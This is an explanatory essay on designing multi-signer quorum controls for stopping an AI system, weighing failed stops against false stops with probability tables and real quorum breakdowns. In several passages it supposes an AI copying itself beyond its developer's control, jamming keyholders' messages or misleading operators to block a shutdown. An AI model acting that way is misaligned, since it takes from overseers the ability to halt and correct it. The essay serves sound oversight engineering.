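# Liveness and safety in quorum control of AI shutdown commands

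## What do safety and liveness mean for a command that needs several signers?

Quorum control guards a powerful machine against misuse by any one person. Several people or institutions each hold a key, and the machine carries out certain commands only when enough of them have approved. Militaries apply the idea to the release of nuclear weapons, where it is called the two-person rule, and companies apply it to large payments. The domain name system, which turns internet names into addresses, also depends on it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers from outside organizations to take part before anyone can activate the hardware that protects the system's master signing key.

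The same arrangement can govern an advanced AI system. A developer might require several approvals before the AI can move large sums or take over new computers, so that a rogue employee or a thief with one stolen key could not misuse it. But someone may also need to stop the AI, perhaps within minutes, and requiring many approvals can delay that too. The designer therefore has to balance protection against misuse with the ability to stop the AI quickly.

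A keyholder is a person or institution whose approval, usually a digital signature, counts towards a command. Under a k-of-n quorum, a command becomes valid once any k of the n keyholders have approved it. A stop command is an instruction to pause or shut down the AI. In the running example, a developer appoints seven keyholders and sets the act threshold, the number of approvals needed to authorize an action, at five. We assume for now that a stop command also needs five.

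### Separate signatures and key shares

In the simpler way of building such a quorum, each keyholder has their own private key. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A program in front of the AI, here called the gate, stores the seven public keys and receives signed copies of the command. It passes the command on once it has valid signatures from five different keyholders. If one keyholder does not answer, another can sign instead, and the signatures already collected remain valid.

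In *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, a draft specification for AI agents, Schrock (2026) lists what a gate of this kind should check. Every signature must cover exactly the same action. No person or device key may count twice, and whoever started the request may not approve it. All signatures must be timestamped within a set window, 15 minutes by default. These rules are sensible for the actions Schrock wrote them for, but they would make a stop harder to authorize if a developer applied them unchanged. Under the default window, a signature made sixteen minutes after the first could not count alongside it. And if one of the seven keyholders files the request to stop, that person cannot approve it, which leaves six people to supply five signatures.

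The alternative is a single key that no member of the group possesses whole. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide one. Treat the secret as a number D, and hide it in a polynomial

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

whose other coefficients are random. Keyholder number 1 receives the value q(1), keyholder number 2 receives q(2), and so on. For a 5-of-7 quorum the polynomial has degree four. Five points fix a curve of degree four, so any five keyholders can work out the curve and read off D, which is q(0). Four points do not: for every possible value of D there is exactly one such curve through them. Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which makes all those values equally likely, so four keyholders who pool their shares know no more about the secret than a stranger does.

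In Shamir's scheme, somebody has to put the key back together to use it, if only for a moment. A threshold signature avoids this. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies a version in which a coordinator picks a group of signers, who first exchange one-time commitments and then each return a share of the signature. The coordinator combines the shares into one signature, which looks as if a single signer had made it and is much more compact than a set of separate signatures. *ROAST* (Ruffing, Jin and Nick) gives the example of Liquid, a payment network attached to Bitcoin, which held its funds under an 11-of-15 rule with separate signatures and had to publish 15 public keys and 11 signatures with each withdrawal.

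The compact form gives the gate less information about who approved. Schrock warns that rebuilding a secret from shares proves only that enough shares were combined, not that distinct humans looked at the action and agreed to it. FROST can also delay a shutdown. Once the coordinator has picked five signers, all five must finish. If one drops offline between the two rounds, the attempt fails and everyone starts again, even though two other keyholders are available. The coordinator can cause the same problem by doing nothing, so a computer not counted as a keyholder may be able to hold up a shutdown. Connolly and colleagues do describe a variant without a coordinator, in which the signers send their messages to one another.

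ROAST addresses the problem of unresponsive signers. The coordinator opens a new signing session whenever enough signers have no unfinished session, so each disruptive signer can spoil only one session at a time. If five of seven keyholders must sign and five are honest, the other two can spoil at most two sessions, and the third succeeds. Preparing a session in advance for every possible group of five would take 21 sessions. Ruffing and colleagues report that in a 67-of-100 test, with signers on different continents, 67 honest signers obtained a signature within a few seconds while the other 33 tried to block it. The brittleness of threshold signatures therefore has a known engineering fix, but it doesn't help when only four of the seven keyholders will sign.

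### The blocking set

A blocking set is a group large enough to prevent a quorum by withholding approval. If m of the n keyholders withhold approval, n − m remain, which is too few for a quorum when n − m is less than k. The smallest blocking set therefore has n − k + 1 members. In the running example, that is 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.

Any three of the seven signers can block a command by not signing it. There are 35 such trios, and their members need not be conspiring. One may be on a flight, another may have died last week, and the third may have read the evidence and concluded that the alarm is false. Schrock's scheme signs and stores refusals so that an auditor could later distinguish them from silence, but at the moment of decision both leave the count at four. With only four signatures, the group cannot authorize any command, including a stop.

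Shamir wrote in 1979 that if a group can act only by unanimous consent, each member's veto can "paralyze" it. By choosing k and n well, he observed, a designer can let a large majority act and a large minority block. It takes k keys to force a command through and n − k + 1 to block one. These numbers always add up to n + 1, which is eight here, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. For robust key storage, Shamir suggested n = 2k − 1, or four of seven, which survives the loss of any three keys and also the theft of any three. Five of seven withstands the theft of four keys but the loss of only two. The three-of-seven rule for the domain name system tolerates the loss of four keys and the theft of two. For dangerous actions by an AI, favoring protection from theft is easy to defend, but whether a stop should need the same number of approvals is a separate choice.

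### Two guarantees

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) found that proving that programs running side by side behave correctly required two kinds of statement. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) described these as a "bad thing" that never happens and a "good thing" that does, and then defined both precisely.

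Formally, a run of a program is an infinite sequence of states, and a property is a set of such runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point, after finitely many steps, from which no continuation can satisfy it. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies it. Two programs writing to the same file at once violate a safety property at an identifiable moment. A request that has waited an hour for an answer has not violated a liveness property, because the answer may still come.

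Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property combines one safety property and one liveness property. The quorum rule, "A command takes effect if, and only if, five keyholders have approved it", is an example. The "only if" half is protocol safety, the guarantee that no command takes effect without the required approvals. A breach happens at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can undo it. The "if" half is a liveness property, which requires that a command with five approvals eventually take effect.

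That second half only guarantees how the machinery behaves. A developer wants a broader kind of liveness, in which a command the keyholders should be able to give eventually takes effect. This holds only if at least five of the seven keyholders are alive, reachable and willing to sign when the need arises, which cryptography cannot ensure.

### A safe protocol and an unsafe world

The word "safety" is misleading here. As the programming newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. This is harmless for a database, but a gate that controls an AI's shutdown command can do nothing while the AI keeps acting.

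Suppose the AI has begun copying itself to computers outside the developer's control. Four keyholders sign a stop command within minutes, but the other three cannot be found. The command needs five approvals, so it does not take effect and the AI keeps copying itself. Protocol safety still holds, because no command has taken effect with fewer than five approvals. The machinery's half of liveness also holds, because it only requires the machinery to act once five approvals arrive.

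One part of Schrock's draft is headed "Fail-closed is the only safe default", meaning that any doubt, defect or missing signature must count as a refusal. This is right for an action, because a doubtful action then does not happen. But if the same rule applies to a stop command, any doubt leaves the AI running. Whether a refusal is safe therefore depends on whether approval is needed to keep the AI running or only to stop it.

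*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a proposal on an online forum, requires a quorum to use the AI rather than to stop it. The AI's inputs and outputs are encrypted, and nobody can exchange readable data with it unless a quorum of key shares is present. The custodians stop the AI by destroying shares until no quorum is possible. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three custodians could do that, so the blocking set becomes the group that can stop the AI. The serious drawbacks are that all use of the AI has to pass through the quorum, and that a fire that destroyed three shares would cut the AI off as completely as a deliberate decision would.

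With actions and stops held apart, there are four ways for a quorum system to go wrong.

| Command | It takes effect and should not | It should take effect and does not |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Unauthorized action: the AI acts without five genuine approvals | Blocked action: a useful action waits or lapses for want of a fifth approval |
| Stop | False stop: the AI halts without good reason, through error, coercion, malice or a stolen key | Failed stop: the AI runs on when it needed halting, or halts too late |

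A high threshold makes unauthorized actions and stops rarer, but it also blocks legitimate ones more often. This tradeoff is usually good for actions, since a blocked action tends to waste time or money, while an unauthorized one may be irreversible. It can be bad for stops, because a blocked stop leaves the AI running, and the harm depends on what it does next.

Protocol safety does not even rule out everything in the middle column. Five honest keyholders who believe a forged incident report can order a false stop with five valid signatures. Schrock concedes that a quorum cannot defeat collusion among the required number of people, or coercion of all of them at once. A harmful action that five keyholders knowingly approve does not appear in the table because it does not violate the protocol.

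### Why "eventually" is not enough

Liveness sets no deadline. In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (2000) writes that liveness is "always an approximation to the property we really care about". He notes that people want a program to finish within a hundred years, but they prove only that it finishes eventually. An AI that halts months after receiving a stop command therefore still satisfies liveness. A shutdown drill cannot show that the guarantee has failed, because the AI might still halt after the observers stop waiting.

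Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. Suppose the AI must halt within ten minutes of the fifth approval. If it is still running at ten minutes and one second, it has broken the rule at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. This fits Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property, provided the clock reading counts as part of the system's state. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) traces the change to the fact that time moves on by itself. It classes a response "eventually" as a classic liveness property, while a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety. An idle gate therefore violates the safety property if it does nothing before the deadline.

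However, the ten minutes in that rule start only at the fifth approval, and in an emergency, collecting the approvals may be the slow part. A stricter rule would require the AI to halt within ten minutes of the alarm. This deadline can conflict with the rule that the AI never halts without five approvals. If only four keyholders have signed when the time runs out, the AI has to break either the approval rule by halting or the deadline by continuing to run. The developer has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

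Even without a deadline, the safety and liveness rules can become impossible to satisfy together. Lamport calls a specification machine closed if a system that has kept its safety rules so far can always go on to meet its liveness requirement. The scheme with seven keyholders, a single threshold of five and no way to replace a lost key is not machine closed. Three keyholders who are asleep or out of range only delay the stop, and how often that delay outlasts the emergency is a matter of probability. But once three have died, the AI can never obey a stop command without breaking the safety rules.

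## How often will the keyholders fail to reach a quorum in time?

Suppose an alarm goes off at three in the morning, and each of the seven keyholders has a 70% chance of returning a valid signature within ten minutes. A five-of-seven stop will then fail about 35% of the time, even though an average of 4.9 keyholders will sign in time. The 70% is illustrative. A developer would have to measure the real figure, but could use the same method to calculate the failure rate.

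### The binomial formula

Suppose a stop command needs signatures from five of seven keyholders, and each keyholder signs before the deadline with probability p = 0.7. Assume for now that the responses are independent, so one keyholder's silence does not make another's more likely. The chance that keyholders 1 to 5 all sign while 6 and 7 do not is then 0.7⁵ × 0.3², or 1.513%. There are 21 possible groups of five, each with the same chance, so the chance that exactly five keyholders sign is 21 × 1.513%, or 31.8%. The stop also succeeds if six sign (24.7%) or all seven do (8.2%). The total chance of success is 64.7%, so the chance of failure is 35.3%.

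For any k-of-n quorum, the chance that at least k keyholders sign in time is

A = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) = n! / (j! (n − j)!) is the number of different groups of j people among n. Statisticians call this the upper tail of the binomial distribution. The failure rate is 1 − A.

The table gives the failure rate for each possible stop threshold with seven keyholders. It also has figures for keyholders who respond 90% of the time, and for a 2% chance of an event that keeps everyone from responding.

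| Approvals needed to stop | p = 70% | p = 70%, with a 2% common event | p = 90% | p = 90%, with a 2% common event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | 35.3% | 36.6% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 4 of 7 | 12.6% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 7 | 2.9% | 4.8% | 0.02% | 2.0% |
| 2 of 7 | 0.4% | 2.4% | under 0.001% | 2.0% |
| 1 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.0% | under 0.001% | 2.0% |

If each keyholder independently has a 70% chance of responding in time, lowering the stop threshold from five approvals to three cuts the failure rate about twelvefold. It also makes a false stop easier, as the next section discusses. More responsive keyholders have a similar effect on the failure rate. If the developer requires five approvals and wants fewer than one stop in a hundred to fail, each keyholder has to respond within ten minutes about 93% of the time, day and night. Few people manage that without a formal on-call duty.

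Some keyholders may be easier to reach than others. Suppose three are on call and respond 95% of the time, while the other four respond only half the time. The average is 69%, almost the same as before, and a five-of-seven stop still fails about 37% of the time. But a three-of-seven stop now fails only 1.1% of the time instead of 2.9%, because the three on-call keyholders can usually complete it alone. Paying for a few very reliable keyholders therefore helps a low threshold much more than a high one.

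Appointing more keyholders in the same proportion does not help a five-of-seven rule. Under a 50-of-70 rule with the same 70% response rate, an average of 49 people would sign in time, one too few, and the stop would fail more than half the time. As the group grows, the share who respond gets closer to 70%, which is slightly less than the five-sevenths required. A 30-of-70 stop would almost never fail, provided the absences really were independent.

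A longer deadline may help a lot. If every keyholder who missed the first ten minutes has another 70% chance of signing in the second ten, each keyholder's chance of signing by the deadline, p, rises to 91%, and the failure rate of a five-of-seven stop drops from 35% to 1.9%. That assumption holds for people who were asleep or in a meeting, but not for someone who has lost the key or died. The failure rate at ten minutes does not show how many of the keyholders who missed that deadline will still not have signed a day later.

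### When keyholders fall silent together

Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. All seven keyholders may use the same messaging service to receive alarms or the same company login to reach their signing keys, and they may all be on the same plane to a conference. Let c be the chance of an event that silences everyone. The stop fails whenever that event happens, and otherwise fails at the rate F that the binomial formula gives, so the overall failure rate is

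c + (1 − c) × F

With c at 2%, a one-of-seven stop fails 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0002 of the time, or about 2.02%. That is about one failure in fifty emergencies, compared with about one in 4,600 under independence. No threshold can bring the failure rate below c. In the table, keyholders at 90% are already at that floor with a three-of-seven rule, so lowering the threshold further gains practically nothing. At that point the developer should work on removing the common cause instead.

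Smaller groups can share a weakness too. Suppose three of the seven keyholders work at the developer's head office, and a power cut there makes all three unreachable. Three people are a blocking set under a five-of-seven rule, so the stop is certain to fail while the power is out. A three-of-seven stop would need signatures from three of the remaining four keyholders and would fail in 35% of such power cuts. A one-of-seven stop would fail in fewer than 1% of them. A lower threshold makes the stop more likely to succeed when an outage affects only some keyholders, but it cannot help when an outage affects all of them.

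The value of c has to reflect conditions in an emergency, which may differ from those on ordinary days. A cyberattack could be the reason for stopping the AI and also take down the company's network. An AI acting against its operators might deliberately interfere with the keyholders' communications. An estimate of c based on ordinary days could therefore be far too low.

### One lost key and one shared account

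The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a leading scholarly body in cryptography, had the simplest kind of quorum failure in 2025. Its members voted from 17 October to 16 November to fill seven posts, using Helios, an online system that encrypts the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that one trustee irretrievably lost a private key, so no one could read the result. The association voided the election and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December, which delayed the outcome by about five weeks.

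The three-of-three rule ensured that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or fix the outcome, and heise online's *WTF* remarks that these cryptographers saw collusion as a much greater risk than locking themselves out. But the rule has a blocking set of one, so a single lost key stops the count. If, for illustration, each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing a key during an election, the count fails 5.9% of the time under three-of-three and 0.12% under two-of-three. The association afterwards replaced the trustee who had lost the key, adopted a written procedure for handling keys, and switched to two-of-three, accepting that two trustees could collude in order to make a lost election less likely.

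Unlike an election, which can be rerun with the same candidates and voters, an emergency can't be repeated, so a developer who discovers a lost key during one has only the remaining keys.

Multichain, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, had a different weakness. All its servers ran under the personal cloud account of its chief executive, Zhaojun, according to a team statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). Multichain used multi-party computation to split signing among these servers, much as a threshold signature splits it among keyholders. In principle, this protects against the loss or corruption of one server. But after Chinese police detained Zhaojun on 21 May 2023, the servers' operators found their access revoked, and nobody on the team could log on.

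The breakdown lasted about eight weeks and ended with the company's closure. Users noticed on 24 May that their transfers were stuck, and according to Binance, the team admitted on 30 May that it could not reach Zhaojun. The Chain Bulletin's *Multichain ceases operations after CEO’s sister was detained in China* describes a partial recovery on 4 June, when relatives logged into the cloud account using information on Zhaojun's home computer and gave engineers limited access. Abnormal transfers out of the service followed on 7 July. Blockworks' *Multichain* puts the unauthorized withdrawals at more than $130 million. A week later the team announced that it was ceasing operations because it lacked money and information. Users had not known the cause of the breakdown for weeks because the team kept the detention quiet. The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO’s sister is detained in China*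 (2023) reports that the team cited local law as its reason.

The binomial formula would have overestimated Multichain's chance of reaching a quorum, even with a careful estimate of p for each server. If one account controls every signer, the chance of reaching a quorum is the chance that the account is available, whatever k and n are. The person who controls the account could also misuse all the keys at once, so the arrangement gave up protocol safety as well as liveness. In the running example, the seven keyholders are close to being a single keyholder if all their keys sit in one company's cloud storage.

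### Vacant seats

The failures at the IACR and Multichain were sudden, but a quorum can also be lost slowly as members leave and nobody replaces them. The US Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees against dismissal and other penalties. The president nominates its three members and the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms, which are staggered to keep the seats from all falling vacant together. The board needs two members to decide a case. MSPB's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Lack of Board Quorum* (2019) records that one member left in March 2015 and another on 6 January 2017. The third stayed on alone for more than two years, unable to issue a decision, and from March 2019 the board had no members.

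The government took more than five years to restore the quorum, on 4 March 2022. Until then, the agency's administrative judges kept issuing initial decisions, but anyone who petitioned the board to review one had to wait. Government Executive (2022) reported that by September 2021 more than 3,400 petitions were pending and the agency was calling its situation the "most dire crisis" in its history. The new members inherited 3,793 cases. According to MSPB's *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory*, they took about eighteen months to halve that number, and nine cases were still open at the end of March 2025, three years after the quorum was restored.

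Staggered terms did not protect the board, because they only spread out the departures. Its liveness depended on the president and the Senate, who were not on the board and had no deadline for filling vacancies. Unfilled vacancies are also a risk in the running example. If one of the seven keyholders leaves and nobody takes over the key, a five-of-seven stop needs five of the remaining six, and its failure rate rises from 35% to 58%. With two vacancies, all five remaining keyholders must sign within ten minutes, and the stop fails 83% of the time. With three, it always fails. The increase from the first vacancy is reason enough to replace a lost key quickly, even while a quorum is still possible. A later section covers how to replace lost keys.

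### Absence and deadlock

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) appeals court, the Appellate Body, also has empty seats, but because appointments need a consensus of member states, so a single objection can block them. The body has seven seats, and three members hear each appeal. The United States has objected to appointments for years, and as terms ran out the body became too small to hear cases. The European Union, in EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), dates the loss of guaranteed access to a binding appeal to 11 December 2019.

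Almost seven years later the deadlock continues. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. Its stated reason is that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that member states never agreed to, and it lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also rejects the argument that the body should operate fully while reform talks go on. Other members dispute this. Some have agreed to send appeals to arbitration instead, but this partial substitute covers only the states that join.

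Losing parties can still file appeals with a body that has no one to hear them. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States itself did so in February 2026, after a panel had ruled on some of its tax credits. Because an unheard appeal keeps a ruling from becoming final, a party can benefit from a breakdown it helped cause. A keyholder who profits from the AI's continued operation could similarly benefit from helping to prevent a quorum.

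The Merit Systems Protection Board and the Appellate Body were both short of members, but a designer would have had to respond to each shortage differently. If keyholders are absent, a designer can allow more time, add other ways of reaching them, and provide substitutes. These measures won't change the decision of a keyholder who has received the alarm, read the evidence and decided against stopping. In the Appellate Body's case, the United States attends the meetings and explains its position, which USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) repeats in writing, so better communication channels would not help. For refusals like this, a designer has to decide in advance whether the keyholders who want to stop may go ahead without the ones who refuse.

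It is harder to decide whether refusals should count as failures, because a refusal may be right. The seven keyholders exist partly to catch false alarms, and a keyholder who withholds approval from a mistaken stop is doing the job properly. Under the earlier definition, a stop has failed only if it was needed. Counting every refusal as a failure would therefore exaggerate the problem, and counting only unanswered messages would understate it by leaving out refusals of needed stops.

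The formula accounts for disagreement if p is the chance that a keyholder is both reachable and willing to sign. If 70% respond in time and 90% of those agree that a genuine emergency justifies a stop, p falls to 63%, and a five-of-seven stop fails 51% of the time instead of 35%. But disagreements are unlikely to be independent. The keyholders look at the same logs and hear the same explanation from the same engineers, so ambiguous evidence may lead several of them to refuse at once. An AI that had misled its operators could cause this without blocking any messages. Such correlated disagreement acts like the common event with chance c, except that a low threshold gives some protection, since one or two keyholders may still recognize the deception.

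### The DNS root key in 2020

The keyholders of the domain name system's master signing key have a better-documented record, because they meet about four times a year and a public video stream shows their work. At each of these key signing ceremonies, at least three of the seven outside representatives help produce the signatures that the system will need for the next three months. For the first ten years, the staff solved every problem on the day of the ceremony. In 2020, two successive ceremonies ran into serious trouble. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), written by the head of IANA, the body that manages the key, describes what happened.

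A ceremony was due on 12 February in El Segundo, California. The day before, during maintenance, a safe containing essential equipment would not open, although the lock indicated that the combination was correct. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into it, and the drilling triggered the safe's anti-burglary defenses, which made the work harder. The representatives had flights to catch, and if they had left before the safe was open, the staff would have had to assemble a new quorum at an unknown later date. The ceremony took place four days late because equipment that all the keyholders depended on had failed, even though every keyholder was present and willing.

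The next ceremony was due on 23 April in Culpeper, Virginia, as the pandemic was closing borders. At the end of March, IANA asked the representatives again whether they could come. Some had withdrawn for personal reasons or because a government or employer forbade travel, and others could not get a flight. *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Davies, 2020) stated that IANA was not highly confident of reaching the normal quorum. The board of ICANN, IANA's parent organization, warned that parts of the internet could fail from July if no ceremony took place, according to *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020).

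The representatives' dispersal around the world made them harder to bribe or arrest together, but during the pandemic it meant that almost none of them could travel to the facility. Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from this kind of threat. The keyholders' risks of theft were independent, but their risks of being unable to fly were strongly correlated. A developer who spreads seven AI keyholders around the world should check which of these risks matters more to a stop. If the keyholders can sign where they are, closed borders do no harm and different time zones help, since some of them will always be awake.

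IANA kept the date but moved the ceremony to El Segundo. Four of the seven representatives sent their credentials to four staff members in the Los Angeles area, who acted as their surrogates. The representatives watched by video and could interrupt. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that only seven people were to be in the room, and that they would produce nine months of signatures instead of three. With the extra signatures, nobody needed to meet again before early 2021.

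This rescue temporarily weakened protocol safety because employees of one organization, instead of outsiders, held four credentials, one more than were needed to activate the key. IANA compensated with video and public scrutiny, and nothing suggests that anyone abused the arrangement. The rescue still illustrates how people under pressure restore liveness by concentrating control of the keys.

The design had always allowed for a ceremony with fewer representatives than usual, but Davies admitted that the conditions for using this option "had not been well defined". IANA revised its written procedures on 7 April, sixteen days before the ceremony. The steps are now in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), which it reviews every year. If the representatives are unavailable, the staff reschedule if time allows. If there isn't time, they film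 the event and drill open the boxes that hold the credentials, unless the representatives can send the box keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. If the trouble looks likely to last, they produce extra signatures in advance.

The example applies only partly to AI because the timescales differ. IANA must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, and the system already has weeks or months of signatures ready, so a four-day delay in February harmed nobody. A group that takes four days to open a safe would be useless against an AI that can do serious damage in an hour. Developers can still copy the habit of regularly exercising the whole procedure with the real people and equipment.

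### Measuring reachability

A scheduled ceremony shows whether keyholders can come when they have months to prepare. To test readiness for an emergency stop, the developer needs unannounced drills at random hours, including nights and holidays. In each drill, every keyholder is asked to sign a test message, because a reply such as "I'm here" does not prove that they can still find and use the key. The test message must differ from a real stop command so that nobody can reuse the signatures to halt the AI.

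Between drills, the developer can check that keyholders still have their keys. IANA requires everyone who holds a share of the recovery key to prove this once a year. With yearly checks, a key lost at a random moment goes unnoticed for six months on average, and with monthly checks for about two weeks. Such a check might have revealed the IACR's missing key before the count, if the trustee had already lost it when the check took place. But a check during the voting would have been too late to save the ballots already encrypted under a three-of-three rule.

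The most useful data to record in a drill are the times at which signatures arrive. Suppose six of the seven keyholders sign after 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 25 minutes, and the seventh never replies. A three-of-seven stop would have taken effect after four minutes and a five-of-seven stop after nine, because a five-of-seven stop has to wait for the fifth-fastest keyholder. With enough drills, the developer can estimate p for any deadline and see how much another ten minutes would help.

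A year of monthly drills gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. With seven keyholders, it yields 84 individual responses. If 70% of them arrive in time, the true p could still plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 80%, even if the responses are independent. The failure rate of a five-of-seven stop is 58% if p is 60% and 15% if p is 80%. For a three-of-seven stop, the figures are 9.6% and 0.5%. Counting only whether each drill reached a quorum is even less informative. After twelve successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 100 successes without a failure to show that the rate is below 3%.

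Events that silence every keyholder at once are hardest to detect when they are rare. If such an event has a 2% chance of coinciding with any given drill, a year of monthly drills will miss it 78% of the time. A single drill with no answers is strong evidence of a shared cause, because independent keyholders who each answer 70% of drills would all be silent together only once in about 4,600 drills. Smaller clusters are also evidence, such as the same three colleagues repeatedly missing the same drills.

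Measuring disagreement requires a separate exercise, because keyholders can answer a test message without deciding whether an alarm is genuine. The developer can give the keyholders a realistic but ambiguous incident report and record who would sign, how long they take and what further evidence they ask for. Keyholders may be more willing to sign in an exercise than when a real shutdown would cost their employer a lot of money, so the results will probably underestimate how often they fail to reach a quorum.

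Random drills take years to reveal rare events, so the developer should also look for them directly. It can list each keyholder's employer, telephone network, login service and key storage location, and mark every entry that appears more than once. It can then run the next drill with one of the shared services switched off. If Multichain had tried this with its chief executive's cloud account, the team would have learned during a planned drill that nobody else could log on to the servers.

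## How many approvals should a stop need compared with an action or a restart?

So far, the running example has required five of the seven keyholders to approve an action and five to approve a stop, but these thresholds can differ. The gate can keep the act threshold, g, at five and check the signatures on a stop command against a lower stop threshold, s. It can also use a third threshold for the command that restarts the AI.

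### Matching stops to refusals

One way to choose s is to require that any group able to refuse an action can also halt it once it is under way. An action needs g approvals, so the smallest group that can refuse it is the blocking set, which has n − g + 1 members. Every such group can stop the AI only if s is no higher than n − g + 1. If the developer also wants to prevent a group from stopping something it could not have refused, s can be no lower than n − g + 1. Together, the two conditions give

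s + g = n + 1

With seven keyholders, if an action needs five approvals, a stop needs three. If an action needed only four, a stop would also need four. If an action needed all seven, any single keyholder could stop the AI.

The rule also ensures that exactly one command succeeds when all seven keyholders respond and each signs either the action or the stop. If five or more sign the action, at most two sign the stop, which is too few. If fewer than five sign the action, at least three sign the stop, which is enough. If s were two, both commands could succeed, because five keyholders could approve the action while the other two stopped it. If s were four, a split of four for the action and three for the stop would leave neither command valid, and the AI would continue what it was already doing. Keyholders may also change their minds, so whatever the thresholds are, the gate needs a rule that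 a valid stop overrides earlier approvals.

If s, the number of approvals a stop needs, is lowered from five to three, blocking a stop takes five silent keyholders instead of three. An AI that interfered with its keyholders' phones would have to cut off two more people.

The rule requires as many keyholders to stop the AI as to refuse an action, but stopping takes more effort. Three keyholders can refuse an action simply by not responding, even if they are asleep, but to stop the AI they have to be awake, find their keys and sign.

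A developer may still prefer a lower s, the number of approvals a stop needs. If s is two, two keyholders can halt something that their five colleagues approved and that the two could not have blocked. This makes sense if the two have learned something new, for example by watching the logs while the others are asleep. It also helps when the AI does something that nobody was asked to approve, since no one had an earlier chance to block it. However, two people who lost a vote can also use a stop to reopen it.

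A higher s makes an AI that evades its controls harder to restrain than one that respects them. With s at four, three keyholders can block an action by refusing permission, but if the AI acts without asking, they need a fourth signature to stop it. With s at five, they need two more signatures.

Computer scientists use the same arithmetic for stored data. *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data* (Gifford, 1979) describes a file with copies on several machines, where each copy has some number of votes. A program must collect r votes to read the file and w votes to change it, and r + w must exceed the total number of votes. Every group of copies large enough for a read then includes at least one that has the latest change. The smallest r that works is the total minus w plus one, which is the formula for s with w in place of g. In one of Gifford's examples, a program can read from any one of three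 copies but must write to all three, and each copy is unavailable 1% of the time. Reads fail about one time in a million and writes fail 3% of the time. A stop corresponds to a read because the designer wants stopping to be the easy operation.

But keyholders don't need the overlap the way a storage system does, where a program might otherwise read an outdated file. For keyholders, the overlap only means that at least one person who approved an action must also sign the command to stop it. The developer may want that as a check on hasty stops, or may decide that two keyholders who did not approve the action should be able to halt the AI by themselves. So s + g = n + 1 is a reasonable default, but a developer can choose other values without breaking the system.

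Copies in Gifford's scheme can also have different numbers of votes. A developer could give an on-call keyholder two votes on a stop, and n in the formula would then be the total number of votes. The stop would succeed more often at night, but a thief who took that keyholder's key would also get two votes.

### The price in false stops

To compare thresholds, the developer needs to estimate how often keyholders will sign a stop for no good reason. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of doing so, and these events are independent. The chance that at least one of the seven does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%, so with s at one, the developer should expect a false stop about every fifteen years. The chance that two or more do so in the same year is about 0.2%, and the chance for three or more is about 0.003%.

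To estimate how often a stop would fail, we use the earlier figures for keyholders who each sign within ten minutes 70% of the time. We also assume a 1% chance per year that the AI has to be stopped.

Requiring two approvals instead of one changes the outcome only when exactly one of the seven keyholders signs. Without an emergency, this happens in 6.59% of years, and the second approval prevents a false stop. In an emergency, it happens 0.357% of the time, and the second approval causes a failed stop. Since the chance of an emergency is 1% per year, the second approval causes a failed stop in 0.00357% of years. It therefore prevents about 1,800 false stops for every failed stop it causes. One approval is better than two only if a failed stop is more than about 1,800 times as bad as a false one.

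In general, let q be each keyholder's yearly chance of a false signal, p the chance of signing in a real emergency, and e the yearly chance of an emergency. A threshold of s is better than s + 1 if the cost of a failed stop, divided by the cost of a false one, is greater than

(1/e) × (q/p)ˢ × ((1 − q)/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻ˢ

With the numbers above, each additional approval divides this break-even ratio by about 230.

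| Approvals needed to stop | Chance of a false stop per year | Chance that a needed stop fails | Cheapest choice if a failed stop costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 6.8% | 0.02% | more than about 1,800 times a false stop |
| 2 of 7 | 0.2% | 0.4% | about 8 to 1,800 times a false stop |
| 3 of 7 | 0.003% | 2.9% | about 0.03 to 8 times a false stop |
| 4 of 7 | 0.00003% | 12.6% | less than about 0.03 times a false stop |
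| 5 of 7 | under 0.000001% | 35.3% | practically nothing |

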